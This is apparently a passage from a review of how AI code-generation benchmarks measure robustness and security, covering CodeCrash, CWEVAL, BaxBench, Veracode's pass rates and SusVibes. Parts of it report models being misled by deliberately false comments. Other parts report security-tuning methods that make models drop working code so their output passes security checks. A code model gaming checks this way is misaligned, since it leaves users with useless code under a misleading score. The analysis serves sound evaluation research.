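GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points or more in each experiment. Spiess and colleagues also counted the programs for which a model got all ten new inputs right, a measure like Robust Pass but across inputs instead of wordings. The share was 56% for GPT-5.2, 83% for GPT-5 Nano and 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-5.2's errors had been independent, its share would have been about 10% (0.796¹⁰), so its errors were concentrated in certain programs.

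GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, oddly did better than the flagship, GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it less prone to overfitting. GPT-5.2 probably answered without reasoning, which would be a simpler explanation. The researchers ran the commercial models with their default settings, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives "none" as that model's default level of reasoning. GPT-5's default is medium, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5*, and it had its reasoning switched on in TREAT. The nine models in TREAT that answered directly scored between 57 and 86 on clean code, so a score of 76 to 80 would be unremarkable for such a model.

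In a further experiment, Spiess and colleagues added instructions about data types and error messages to the prompt. GPT-5.2's score on the original programs and inputs fell from 99% to 76.2%, almost the same as its 76.0% on new inputs. The 99% seems to depend on the exact published question. Contamination could explain this, since CRUXEval has been public since 2024, although a model that had memorised the answers would probably still recall most of them after a small change in the instructions. An unnoticed difference between the runs could also be responsible. Repeating the experiment at several reasoning settings would help to distinguish these explanations. Until then, the result is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is unusually sensitive to the way a program is written.

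TREAT combines all its structural changes in one program, while Spiess and colleagues test renaming separately from the rest. Spiess and colleagues also add no false comments, so their results don't show whether one would mislead GPT-5.2.

In the same study, the prompt caused some mistakes that looked like poor understanding. Some of the new inputs made the programs crash, so the correct answer was the error that Python would raise. GPT-5.2 named the correct error in only 14.8% of these cases. The instructions in the standard prompt were to give an output value, with no mention of errors. Adding an instruction and an example about errors raised GPT-5.2's figure to 80.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 48.6% to 98.2%. The models could predict most of the crashes but had followed the original instructions too literally.

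### When the system can check its own output

A model that misreads a program may get a chance to correct itself. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch et al., 2025) studies a system that translates programs from C to Rust, a language that rules out many of C's memory errors. The model writes a translation and the Rust compiler checks it. If the translation compiles, a testing tool runs the C and Rust versions on many random inputs, looking for a difference in behaviour. Any error goes back to the model, which gets up to five attempts in total. A translation counts as a success if the tool finds no difference within a time limit, which is good evidence that the programs are equivalent but not proof.

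The team used 50 C files, 30 of them private automotive code that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. With GPT-4o mini, pass@5 was 0.69 with one attempt per run, 0.78 with two and 0.79 with five, so nearly all of the benefit came from the first round of feedback.

Weiss and colleagues then rewrote the C files in 51 ways, including misspelled comments, new variable names, dead code and rearranged loops. Most had little effect. The main exception was a rewrite in which a language model moved blocks of code into separate functions. Averaged over random sets of 20 rewrites, pass@5 fell by 0.01 without feedback and did not fall with feedback. Feedback may have repaired the few mistakes that the rewrites caused, but a difference of 0.01 is too small to show this. Some failures occurred because the testing tool could not connect to the rewritten code.

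These mild results are consistent with CodeCrash. The researchers wanted changes that occur in real projects, so they did not add comments designed to mislead. A model can also translate a confusing line into Rust without working out what it does, but to predict the output it has to get every step right.

The study also questions whether worst-case scoring suits a system of this kind. A score like Robust Pass makes sense when nobody can tell a good translation from a bad one, because variation in the results is then a sign of fragility. A system with a reliable check, or oracle, can benefit from that variation by translating several versions of the same file and keeping any translation that passes. When each file was scored by its best result, the rewrites raised pass@5 by up to 9% compared with the original code. Part of this gain comes from having more attempts, since GPT-4o mini also kept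 improving when it translated the unaltered files up to 20 times.

### Whether following a false comment is a mistake

Python ignores comments when it runs a program, so the code alone determines what the program returns. A model that predicts a different result because of a comment is wrong. Lam and colleagues take this view and say the models rely too much on natural language.

Comments in real projects usually contain useful information, and programmers rely on them. Suppose that comments about return values are right 95% of the time in ordinary code, and that a model answering directly would be right 60% of the time without them. The model would then do best to follow the comments. The hints in CodeCrash are always wrong, so this policy would fail on every question that includes one. The test penalises a habit that may serve users well elsewhere, and the model isn't warned that these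 comments are unusual.

This defence is strongest when a model cannot work out the answer itself. It is consistent with the finding that wrong hints did much less harm once models reasoned step by step, since a model that can trace the program has less need of a hint. But it does not justify following a hint after the model has found the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly traced one function to a value of 4, then reported 3, the number in the hint. GPT-4o also traced a program correctly, then accepted a comment's false claim that one of the program's steps had no effect.

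A further experiment removes most of the ambiguity. Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments and anything else that was not code. After this instruction, following a comment is an error on either view. These are DeepSeek-V3's scores on the LeetCode programs:

| How the model answers | Clean code | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
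| Step by step | 92.1 | 70.2 | 82.1 |

When the model answered directly, the instruction made almost no difference. Its score was still 26 points lower than on clean code, so an inability to do the task cannot explain the loss. When it worked step by step, the instruction recovered about half of the points lost to the comments. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B also gained almost nothing from the instruction when answering directly. This is good evidence that these models, all from 2024, could not simply disregard a comment when told to. Nobody has published the same experiment for GPT-5 or Qwen3-235B, so it is unclear whether Qwen3-235B's large loss in TREAT reflects the same inability or a choice to trust the comments.

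If following a false comment is always a failure, TREAT's method of averaging the losses from comments and hints with those from structural changes is sound, and the ideal result is no loss. If comments are legitimate evidence, that average mixes two abilities. The 9.5% drop from structural changes still measures robustness, although renaming also removes true information. The drops from false text measure how much a model relies on that text, but a test with only false comments cannot show whether the model relies on comments too much. The test would also need true comments and a way to credit a model that points out a conflict between the comment and the code. In a real project, pointing out the conflict is often the most useful response, because the comment may describe what the programmer intended and the code may contain the bug. An output-prediction test cannot credit this response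 because it accepts only a single value.

A small drop in score can also hide a model's reliance on false comments. Lam and colleagues ran the test in reverse on CRUXEval, giving models the output and asking for any input that would produce it. When the models answered directly, false comments raised their scores by 4.2% on average. In one case, GPT-4o followed the comments in treating most of the program's operations as irrelevant, so it chose an input that avoided them all, which happened to be a valid answer. Under a benchmark that measured only losses, this would have counted as robustness, even though the model had relied on the false comments.

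## How generated code is checked for security flaws

In 2021, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues made the first well-known attempt to measure how often AI-written code is insecure. They had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, complete unfinished programs in situations prone to serious flaws. Kadam notes that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

That result comes from an obsolete model tested on tasks selected for their security risk, so it doesn't show how secure ordinary generated code is today. Any such percentage also depends on how the benchmark decides whether code is secure. Security benchmarks use static analysers, tests that run an attack, and LLM judges, and these methods often disagree about the same program.

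### Static analysers

Most security benchmarks rely on static analysers. These tools scan source code and return warnings, usually with a line number and a CWE type for each. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, converts the code into a database, then queries it for known kinds of mistake. Scanning takes little compute and doesn't require a test for each program, but people have to write rules for every language and type of flaw.

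Some analysers also need code that compiles. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of generated C and C++ programs, CodeQL could not analyse files that failed to compile because of syntax errors or unsupported libraries. A benchmark that counted these files as free of warnings would give a model a better score for writing code that does not compile.

To catch the path traversal flaw in the upload function, an analyser has to treat the file name as user input. A benchmark may include the function without the web request that supplies the name, and a rule that starts from incoming requests would then have no input to trace. If the model adds a check that blocks only some malicious names, a rule that accepts any check of that form will miss the flaw. A sound check in a form the analyser doesn't recognise can cause a false alarm.

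*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows that a real CodeQL rule can both miss insecure code and flag secure code. The rule looks for unsafe ways of checking a web address, such as testing only how the address starts or ends. It caught two insecure programs but missed two others that differed only slightly, and it flagged a secure one.

Researchers describe an analyser's errors using recall, the share of flawed programs that it flags, and precision, the share of flagged programs that are flawed. Low recall makes generated code look safer than it is, while low precision makes it look more dangerous.

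Analysers differ widely in how much they flag. Kadam's review cites a study in which CodeQL flagged between 9.1% and 17% of the generated programs, while Bandit flagged between 28% and 46%. The figures appear to come from *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023), which used both tools on code from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. Even at the closest values, 28% and 17%, the tools would give different results for at least 11% of the programs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports a wider gap. In one comparison, the security score was 0.99 with CodeQL, 0.75 with Bandit and 0.65 with a third analyser, Bearer. The choice of analyser also affected whether PromSec, a technique for making generated code safer, seemed to work.

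Disagreement alone doesn't show which tool is wrong. Some of it reflects different standards, since Bandit also warns about coding practices that are dangerous only in certain settings. Measuring recall requires a set of flaws that people have confirmed. In their 2025 paper on the detection system IRIS, Li, Dutta and Naik used 120 such flaws in existing Java projects. Kadam reports that CodeQL found 27 of them, a recall of 22.5%.

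*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) provides the most useful check of generated code. It compares human reviews of 1,080 generated samples with the results of two analysers.

| | Samples rated secure | Verdicts that match human review |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 61% | – |
| Semgrep | 60% | 65% |
| CodeQL | 80% | 61% |

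Out of every 100 samples, Semgrep flags 40 as insecure, close to the actual 39, but 35 of its verdicts are wrong. It must therefore flag about 22 of the insecure samples and 18 of the secure ones, so its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out in the total. The same calculation gives CodeQL a recall of about 26%, close to the result for Java. A tool that called every sample secure would also match human review 61% of the time.

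These errors matter even if a benchmark reports only a total, because misses and false alarms may cancel out for one model but not for another. Models write code in different styles, and an analyser handles some styles better than others. A technique that changes the style of the code could therefore raise the score without making the code safer.

### The dispute over CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval, which Bhatt and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, has its own static analyser, the Insecure Code Detector. The benchmark takes vulnerable code from open-source projects and gives the model either the lines before it or a summary of what it does. The model writes its own version, and the detector checks the result.

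The detector's developers report a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. At those rates, it would flag 79 of every 100 insecure programs and raise about three false alarms. But when Peng and colleagues ran it on the benchmark's own 1,916 vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562, or 29%. They attribute the low detection rate to the samples, which are incomplete snippets with syntax errors and missing dependencies.

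Both results can be correct, because the developers checked the detector's verdicts by hand, while Peng and colleagues tested whether it would still flag code removed from its original file. The low figure shows that the detector's verdict can depend on how much of the program it receives, but it is not a general estimate of recall.

Neither result comes from a neutral party, since Peng and colleagues were presenting a rival benchmark. A third comparison, in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025), also casts doubt on the 79%, although that paper too was introducing a competing tool. On three sets of generated programs, the detector agreed with human reviewers 57.5% to 73.3% of the time. It put the share of secure programs 26 to 40 percentage points higher than the reviewers did, so it must have missed many flaws.

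### Tests that run an attack

A security test runs the program with a hostile input and checks the result, so it doesn't matter how the program defends against that input. One safe version of the upload function might reject a hostile file name, and another might remove the dangerous part. Both would pass because neither writes a file outside the folder. The incomplete check that an analyser could wrongly accept fails this test, but only if the tester includes a file name that gets past it.

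Peng and colleagues call this approach outcome-driven and apply it to several kinds of harm. To find programs that an attacker could stall, they set a time limit. For C programs, they use a tool that reports illegal memory access while the code runs. To detect SQL injection, in which hostile text becomes part of a database command, they check whether the data is still intact.

Each task comes with at least two working reference programs, one secure and one insecure, which are used to check the tests themselves. The secure program has to pass every test, and the insecure one has to pass the functional tests but fail at least one security test. This shows that the task can be solved securely and that the tests can separate secure code from insecure code, at least for these two programs.

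The main drawback of CWEVAL's benchmark is the expert labour it requires. Programmers checked each of its 119 tasks by hand, covering 31 CWE types in five programming languages. CyberSecEval is far larger because its developers gathered its code automatically. CWEVAL's tasks also use as few outside libraries as possible, which makes them easier to run but less like real projects.

The tests can raise false alarms, for instance if a safe program exceeds the time limit on an overloaded computer. The greater weakness is that passing them rules out only the attacks that someone wrote. The upload function might block every malicious file name but still replace one user's file when another user uploads a file with the same name, which a path traversal test would not detect. A function that saves nothing would also pass that test, which is why newer benchmarks score functionality and security together.

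Security tests can also be used to measure what analysers miss. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared security tests with analysers on working programs. Between 62.0% and 87.3% of these programs failed at least one security test, and the analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure ones. In the best case, Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable web applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

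A warning was not strong evidence of a flaw either. Of the DeepSeek programs that an analyser flagged, 75% were insecure, compared with 62% of all working DeepSeek programs. This modest improvement over chance was the only one the study found.

A recall of 4.2% to 5.6% is far below the 26% for CodeQL and 56% for Semgrep calculated from Firouzi and Ghafari's results. Differences in the types of flaw probably explain part of the gap. An attack can exploit a missing protection, such as a limit on upload size, and an analyser may have no suspicious line to flag. The comparison also treats the security tests as ground truth, so it cannot reveal flaws that both the tests and the analysers missed.

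### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the program as text, often with the task or a type of flaw to look for, and returns a verdict with reasons. It needs no working build or handwritten rules, only one model call. A judge might flag the upload function's unchecked file name, its missing size limit and the risk of overwriting another user's file. It might also wrongly accept a comment that the name has already been checked, as models did with false comments in CodeCrash.

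Language models used as judges to check code for security flaws tend to raise false alarms. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* used Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B as judges and found many false alarms, including a report of a logging flaw in a program that did no logging.

A test that contains mostly insecure code can hide this tendency. Mou and colleagues used 54 scenarios from the Copilot study to build *CoV-Eval*, a benchmark in which models complete, repair and classify code. They concluded that most of the 20 models they tested were good at identifying vulnerable code. But 477 of the 531 programs in the detection test appear to be vulnerable. A model that answered "vulnerable" every time would have 100% recall and 90% precision, giving a combined F1 score of 94.64. Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B had exactly this recall and F1 score, and no model had a higher F1. A high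 score on this test therefore does not show that a model can tell safe code from unsafe code.

The team trained a better judge for CoV-Eval, called VC-Judge, by starting with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and training it on code with known flaws. Three master's students labelled 216 generated programs, and the rest of the training data came from the 531 programs in the detection test and from BigVul, a collection of real flaws and their repairs. The training tasks included judging, classifying and repairing code.

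The team also made the judge's task easier. Each CoV-Eval scenario has a known risk, so VC-Judge only has to check whether the program contains that one type of flaw. For the upload function, it would check for path traversal and ignore the missing size limit.

The next table compares several evaluators with human reviewers. Each cell gives the share of programs on which the evaluator and the reviewers agreed. The number in brackets is how far the evaluator's security rate was above or below the reviewers' rate, in points.

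| Evaluator | Original scenarios | Harder scenarios | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 63.4% (+34.0) | 71.3% (+37.3) | 55.8% (+36.3) |
| CyberSecEval's detector | 58.8% (+40.3) | 73.3% (+25.8) | 57.5% (+38.3) |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained as a judge | 57.4% (+16.7) | 68.3% (+19.2) | 57.9% (+32.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.4% (−13.4) | 72.5% (0.0) | 71.7% (−8.3) |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% (−13.0) | 70.8% (−7.9) | 70.4% (+2.1) |
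| VC-Judge | 78.2% (+1.4) | 74.2% (+6.3) | 77.9% (−3.8) |

(At least one figure for CodeQL on the harder scenarios must be wrong. If it agreed with people on 71.3% of the programs, the two security rates could differ by at most 28.7 points.)

Training raised agreement by 6 to 21 points over the original Llama model. VC-Judge's security rates were also much closer to the human rates than the analysers' were. But it misjudged roughly one program in four, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that it falls short of human experts. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged more than a quarter of the programs in the harder scenarios, but its errors again cancelled out, so its overall rate was exactly right.

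VC-Judge's lead over GPT-4 Turbo is small on the first two sets. The percentages fit sets of 216 and 240 programs, which would make the lead four programs in each. The students also labelled 216 programs for training. If these are the same programs as in the first set, VC-Judge was trained on the answers to one of its tests, and its 78.2% overstates its performance.

Mou and colleagues also tested VC-Judge on vulnerable code from CyberSecEval, where it detected 89% to 100% of the flaws, depending on the language, compared with 70% to 88% for GPT-4o. These figures measure recall and come without a false-alarm rate, so they have the same weakness as the detection test.

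### What Veracode's pass rate means

The best-known security score for generated code comes from Veracode, which sells security tools, including a static analyser. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model completes 80 functions from comments that describe what the code should do. The tasks cover four languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination, and the prompts contain no security advice. Veracode then checks the code with its own analyser.

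The average pass rate was 55% in the spring. In July it was 56%, and GPT-5.5 ranked first at 68%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62% and called this the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

The results by type of flaw show a much smaller change. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, collected the figures for July and October and found that they were inconsistent with the published average.

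| Pass rate | Spring | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of these four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Published average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

(In cross-site scripting, an attacker's text runs as a script in another user's browser. In log injection, it creates false entries in a program's records.)

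Each type of flaw has 20 tasks, so the average of the four rates should equal the overall average. The two already differed in the spring, and the gap had doubled by October. This may be because the published average covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns include older ones. Vonk found that the 62% matches the average of the 18 models in the October ranking. July's ranking had only 11 models, so some of the six-point rise may come from the choice of models. The rise therefore shows that the models in October's ranking scored higher than those in July's, but not how much any family of models improved.

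The top score has also barely changed. Veracode's October release gives the previous record as 68%, but an earlier release reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini (Veracode, 2025). If each model attempts every task once, the difference between 72% and the new top score of 73% is about one task.

A pass rate of 56% means that in 56% of the programs, Veracode's analyser did not find the type of flaw it was checking for. The other 44% cannot be read as the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable, because Veracode chose tasks that a programmer can complete either safely or unsafely, and much ordinary code involves no such choice. The average also depends largely on the mix of flaws. In July, the pass rate would have been about 85% with only the two easy types and about 14% with only the two hard types.

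The analyser's errors add further uncertainty. If p is the true share of insecure programs, then

share flagged = recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)

where the false alarm rate is the share of secure programs that the analyser flags. With 44% flagged, a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% would put p at 52%. A recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 20% would put it at 32%. These error rates are only illustrations, and the spring update gives none for Veracode's analyser. The very low rates for log injection and cross-site scripting deserve particular caution, because a strict rule can produce the same result as careless code. Human review of a sample of the flagged programs would help to separate the two.

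Veracode explains these low rates differently. It says that to avoid either flaw, a model has to track user input through several steps of a program, whereas it can write a safe database query by copying a familiar pattern. This is plausible, and would also explain why models that reason before answering did better in July, at 56% against 51% for the others. But analysers also have difficulty tracking data through a program, so the scores may be least reliable for the types of flaw on which models score worst.

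Veracode has a commercial interest in these results, and its July release recommends its own products as a solution. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check the analyser's findings independently. The July tests also ran models without the tools and human review that often accompany them in practice. A coding agent that scans and repairs its own code might score higher. But if it used the same analyser as the benchmark, a higher score would be weak evidence that its code was safer.

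## Scoring function and security together

Veracode's test would count a program that does nothing as secure, because the analyser would find no flaw in it. To measure how often a model writes code that is both useful and safe, a benchmark has to test each program for both.

### Why separate scores mislead

Methods for making generated code safer sometimes produce programs that do almost nothing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, by Dai, Xu and Tao, gives an example in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a function that creates text files in a given directory and puts a random digit in each. The function passed all its tests but had a path traversal flaw, because it didn't check the directory name. With CodeGuard+, a method that steers a model towards secure code as it writes, the model kept the import statements and the function's first line but left out the code that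 creates and fills the files, so the new version would pass any security test.

Even without such extreme cases, two separate scores leave a wide range of possibilities. Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks, and 80 of the programs work and 60 are secure. Only 20 programs are broken, so at least 40 of the 60 secure ones must work. The joint rate, the share of tasks on which the code is both functional and secure, therefore lies between 40% and 60%. For any functional rate F and security rate S,

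max(0, F + S − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(F, S)

Multiplying the two rates gives 48%, but this is the share of programs that both work and are secure only if working programs are as likely to be secure as broken ones. Broken programs may be secure more often because some leave out the risky step, and in that case the true share is lower.

Many studies of secure code generation measured F on one set of tasks and S on another, so even these limits don't apply to their results. HumanEval's problems are so simple that almost any solution is secure, and most security benchmarks have no functional tests. A model that was good at algorithms but avoided files, databases and passwords could do well on both sets.

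### Joint and conditional rates

CWEVAL, a benchmark of 119 tasks by Peng and colleagues, reports a joint rate called func-sec@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes both the functional and the security tests. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts only the programs that pass both kinds of test. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula under the name sec_pass@k, which it credits to CodeGuard+.

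A third score, the conditional rate, looks only at programs that work and gives the share of them that are secure. If a model writes ten programs, of which eight work and five of those eight are secure, the three rates are as follows:

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Functional rate | 8/10 = 80% | How often does the code work? |
| Joint rate | 5/10 = 50% | How often does a request produce code that works and is secure? |
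| Conditional rate | 5/8 = 62.5% | If the code works, how likely is it to be secure? |

The joint rate is better for choosing a model. The conditional rate measures the risk of accepting any code that passes its functional tests.

Large values of k are even harder to interpret here than for pass@k. In the example, func-sec@5 is 99.6%, because nearly every group of five programs contains at least one that is both functional and secure. But a user would have to know which one it is, and can't find that out from functional tests. On CWEVAL in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 50.2% with k = 1, 65.3% with k = 10 and 70.7% with k = 50. Its functional rate with one attempt was 80.8%, so about 62% of its working programs were secure.

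Comparing models by their conditional rates also requires care, because each model's rate covers a different set of tasks. A weak model may solve only easy tasks, which may also be easier to make secure. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing models only on the tasks that all of them solved, but that set may be small.

### When a safer model writes less working code

Peng and colleagues used joint scoring to re-examine SafeCoder, a method that trains a model further on secure and insecure examples. SafeCoder's developers had measured function and security on separate benchmarks, and found that it made CodeLlama-7B's code much more secure without making it less functional. The results on CWEVAL were very different:

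| Model, one attempt per task | Functional | Joint | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 30.8% | 13.8% | 45% |
| CodeLlama-7B with SafeCoder | 15.4% | 7.4% | 48% |

SafeCoder halved the joint rate but slightly raised the conditional rate, the share of working programs that were secure. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether, which a functional benchmark of algorithm problems would not reveal.

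Dai, Xu and Tao tested SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and two other methods: SVEN, which also trains the model further, and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds no flaws. They used two collections of more than 1,000 tasks each and checked every program for both function and security. Many of the methods performed worse than the unmodified model on this combined measure, in some cases by more than 50%. They often removed the vulnerable lines without replacing them, or produced code unrelated to the task.

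The same researchers consider the joint rate too strict, because a program that fails one functional test may need only a small repair. They propose a score called SAFE, which gives partial credit for passing some functional tests but none if the program is insecure. This may reflect a programmer's experience better. But a program that fails one test may also be missing the feature that creates the security risk, so partial credit can bring back some of the problem joint scoring was meant to solve.

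### From short functions to whole back ends

CWEVAL's tasks are short functions that experts wrote and checked by hand. *SeCodePLT* (2024) was designed to be larger while still using tests that run the code. It started with examples that people had checked, each with a task description, a vulnerable program, a repaired program, and functional and security tests. A language model then reworded the descriptions and renamed the variables and functions, producing up to ten samples per example. A sample was kept only if both programs worked and only the repaired one passed the security tests.

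The first version had 1,345 Python samples, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a later evaluation that reuses them. The version published by Nie, Wang and colleagues (2025) has more than 5,900, in Python, C, C++ and Java. Many are variations on the same example, so they are not all independent problems. For some types of Python flaw, a rule rather than a test checks the code. The researchers tested five models and the Cursor coding agent, and found weaknesses that included code injection and access control.

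Sources disagree about whether the first version could measure the joint rate. *aiXamine* describes separate functional and security tests for each sample, while Dai, Xu and Tao report that that version had no unit tests for function. They added an average of 7.5 tests per task by having a model propose inputs and running the benchmark's reference solutions to get the expected outputs.

In BaxBench, a model must write a complete back end, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers users' requests. The benchmark combines 28 applications with 14 frameworks (libraries for building such software) to make 392 tasks in six programming languages. Functional tests send ordinary requests to the finished application, and security experts wrote attacks that send hostile ones. Some checks also search the application's database for passwords stored without protection. The tests don't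 depend on how the model wrote the code, so the same ones work for all 14 frameworks.

One of the applications is a calculator that receives an expression as text and returns the result. The easiest solution is to let the programming language run the expression as code, which gives correct answers but also runs anything else a user sends. A safe version has to restrict the input first. Secure calculators were about 15% longer than insecure ones, compared with an average difference of 5.9% across all the tasks. A model could therefore pass the functional tests with less code by ignoring security.

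In February 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest functional rate, 60%, but a joint rate of about 29%. The best joint rate was 35%, for o3-mini. For each model, the attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working back ends. Vero and colleagues describe their joint rates as upper bounds, because the applications may have flaws that none of the attacks cover.

These rates also depend on the choice of applications. When the prompt did not mention security, nearly all the working versions of the logging service allowed log injection, while SQL injection was rare in every application except a forum. Veracode's results showed the same contrast. So a benchmark with more logging services and fewer databases would give lower joint rates for the same models.

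### Real repositories

*A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 120 tasks, made from 40 known flaws in open-source web projects and two altered versions of each. The tasks cover five languages, and half are in PHP. The model receives the project with the vulnerable code removed and has to write the missing part. A static analyser then checks the result, using rules that experts wrote for that flaw. Such rules should be more accurate than general ones, although they can still miss flaws.

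A.S.E does not report a joint rate as its main result. Its overall score is

0.6 × security + 0.3 × quality + 0.1 × stability

where security is the share of attempts that reduce the number of warnings, and stability measures how similar a model's results are over three runs. Quality sounds like a functional score, but it only requires that the new code fits into the project and passes syntax and other basic checks. An empty function with valid syntax could therefore get full marks for quality, and for security too if it removed the warnings.

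Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 63.0, based on scores of 46.7 for security, 91.6 for quality and 75.0 for stability. (The paper's introduction gives 52.8, but only 63.0 agrees with the formula.) At the other end of the ranking, o3 scored 0.4 for both security and quality but 98.9 for stability, because it failed consistently. Stability contributed nearly all of its overall score of 10.2, whereas a joint rate would have been close to zero.

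SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, runs both functional and security tests. To make a task, the researchers find a past change that repaired a security flaw in a Python project, go back to the version just before it, and delete the whole vulnerable feature. A coding agent must then rewrite it. The functional tests come from the old version, and the security tests come from the change that repaired the flaw. The 186 tasks cover 79 CWE types, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

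One task is to write the function that checks a password in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable password. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately when there was no usable password to check, so an attacker could measure the response times to find out which usernames exist. Because its answers were correct, a functional test that compares only outputs would not detect this.

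The table shows the results for the agent program SWE-agent. The conditional rates are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Functional | Joint | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 35% |

Claude 4 Sonnet wrote far more working code than Gemini 3 Pro but slightly less code that both worked and was secure. The second difference is only two tasks. The prompts in these runs included a general reminder about security, so the failures were not due to the lack of one.

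Zhao and colleagues also compared the models on tasks that all four had solved, averaging the results over three agent programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's working code was secure 30.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for Kimi K2, 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most secure of the four, but its lead is too small to support that. It solved at most 37 tasks with any of the agent programs, so the shared set can be no larger, and the lead over Kimi K2 is about three tasks at most.

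| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | What decides security | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEVAL, January 2025 | 119 functions | 5 | Security tests | GPT-4o: 50% joint |
| BaxBench, February 2025 | 392 back ends | 6 | Expert-written attacks | o3-mini: 35% joint |
| A.S.E, 2025 | 120 gaps in repositories | 5 | Custom analyser rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 63.0 weighted score |
| SeCodePLT, 2025 | Over 5,900 samples | 4 | Security tests, some rules | Weaknesses in injection and access control |
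| SusVibes, December 2025 | 186 features in repositories | 1 | Tests from real repairs | Claude 4 Sonnet: 12% joint |

The joint rates fall as the tasks get larger, from 50% to 35% to 12%. The models, flaws and tests also differ, so the drop doesn't show that models write less secure code in larger projects. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to test for the same flaw in tasks of different sizes.

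### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) scores function and security together, using 150 real flaws in seven languages. Of these, 115 are public, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. Each flaw appears in three tasks, giving 450 tasks in total. In the function task, the agent rewrites only the functions that contained the flaw, 155 lines on average. In the file task, it writes whole files, averaging 1,782 lines. In the repository task, it rebuilds a larger part of the project, averaging 4,120 lines.

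The name of the repository task is somewhat misleading. The agent rebuilds the whole project in only 68 of the 150 cases, and in nine cases the task removes only the files that contained the flaw.

The specifications describe what the code should do and never mention security. Qwen3.8-Max drafted them from the vulnerable project without seeing the repair. A second agent, running the same model, saw the repair and rewrote any passage that required the vulnerable design or gave away the solution. Five security experts then checked every clause. Qwen3.8-Max was also one of the six models tested, and several of the researchers work for the Qwen team at Alibaba. It ranked in the middle, so there is no obvious sign that these connections gave it an advantage.

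Agents can build and run the project but never see the tests used to score them. When an agent finishes, the system copies only the files it was allowed to edit into a fresh environment, rebuilds the project and runs functional and security tests. The experts had to rewrite the tests for the public flaws because many of the originals searched the source code for particular words. Wu and colleagues found a related problem in SusVibes, where one Django test checks whether the code calls a particular protective function, so it can fail a program that achieves the same protection in another way. Zhao and colleagues had reviewed their tests by hand to reduce this problem.

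Three control solutions check whether the new tests work:

| Control | What it contains | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The real repair | Passes both sets of tests |
| Empty | The project with the code still missing | Fails both sets of tests |
| Comment-only | The vulnerable code, with the repair pasted in as comments | Fails the security tests |

The comment-only solution behaves exactly like the vulnerable program but contains the full text of the repair in comments. If it passes, the test result depends on the code's text instead of its behavior.

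### What an empty solution scores

Wu and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the empty solution and do not reconcile them. They say that security alone does not measure success because an empty solution, which implements nothing, passes every security test. But in their control run, the empty solution failed both sets of tests on 754 of 762 candidate tasks. They removed the seven flaws that the other eight tasks belonged to, so an empty solution never passes the security tests on the final 450 tasks.

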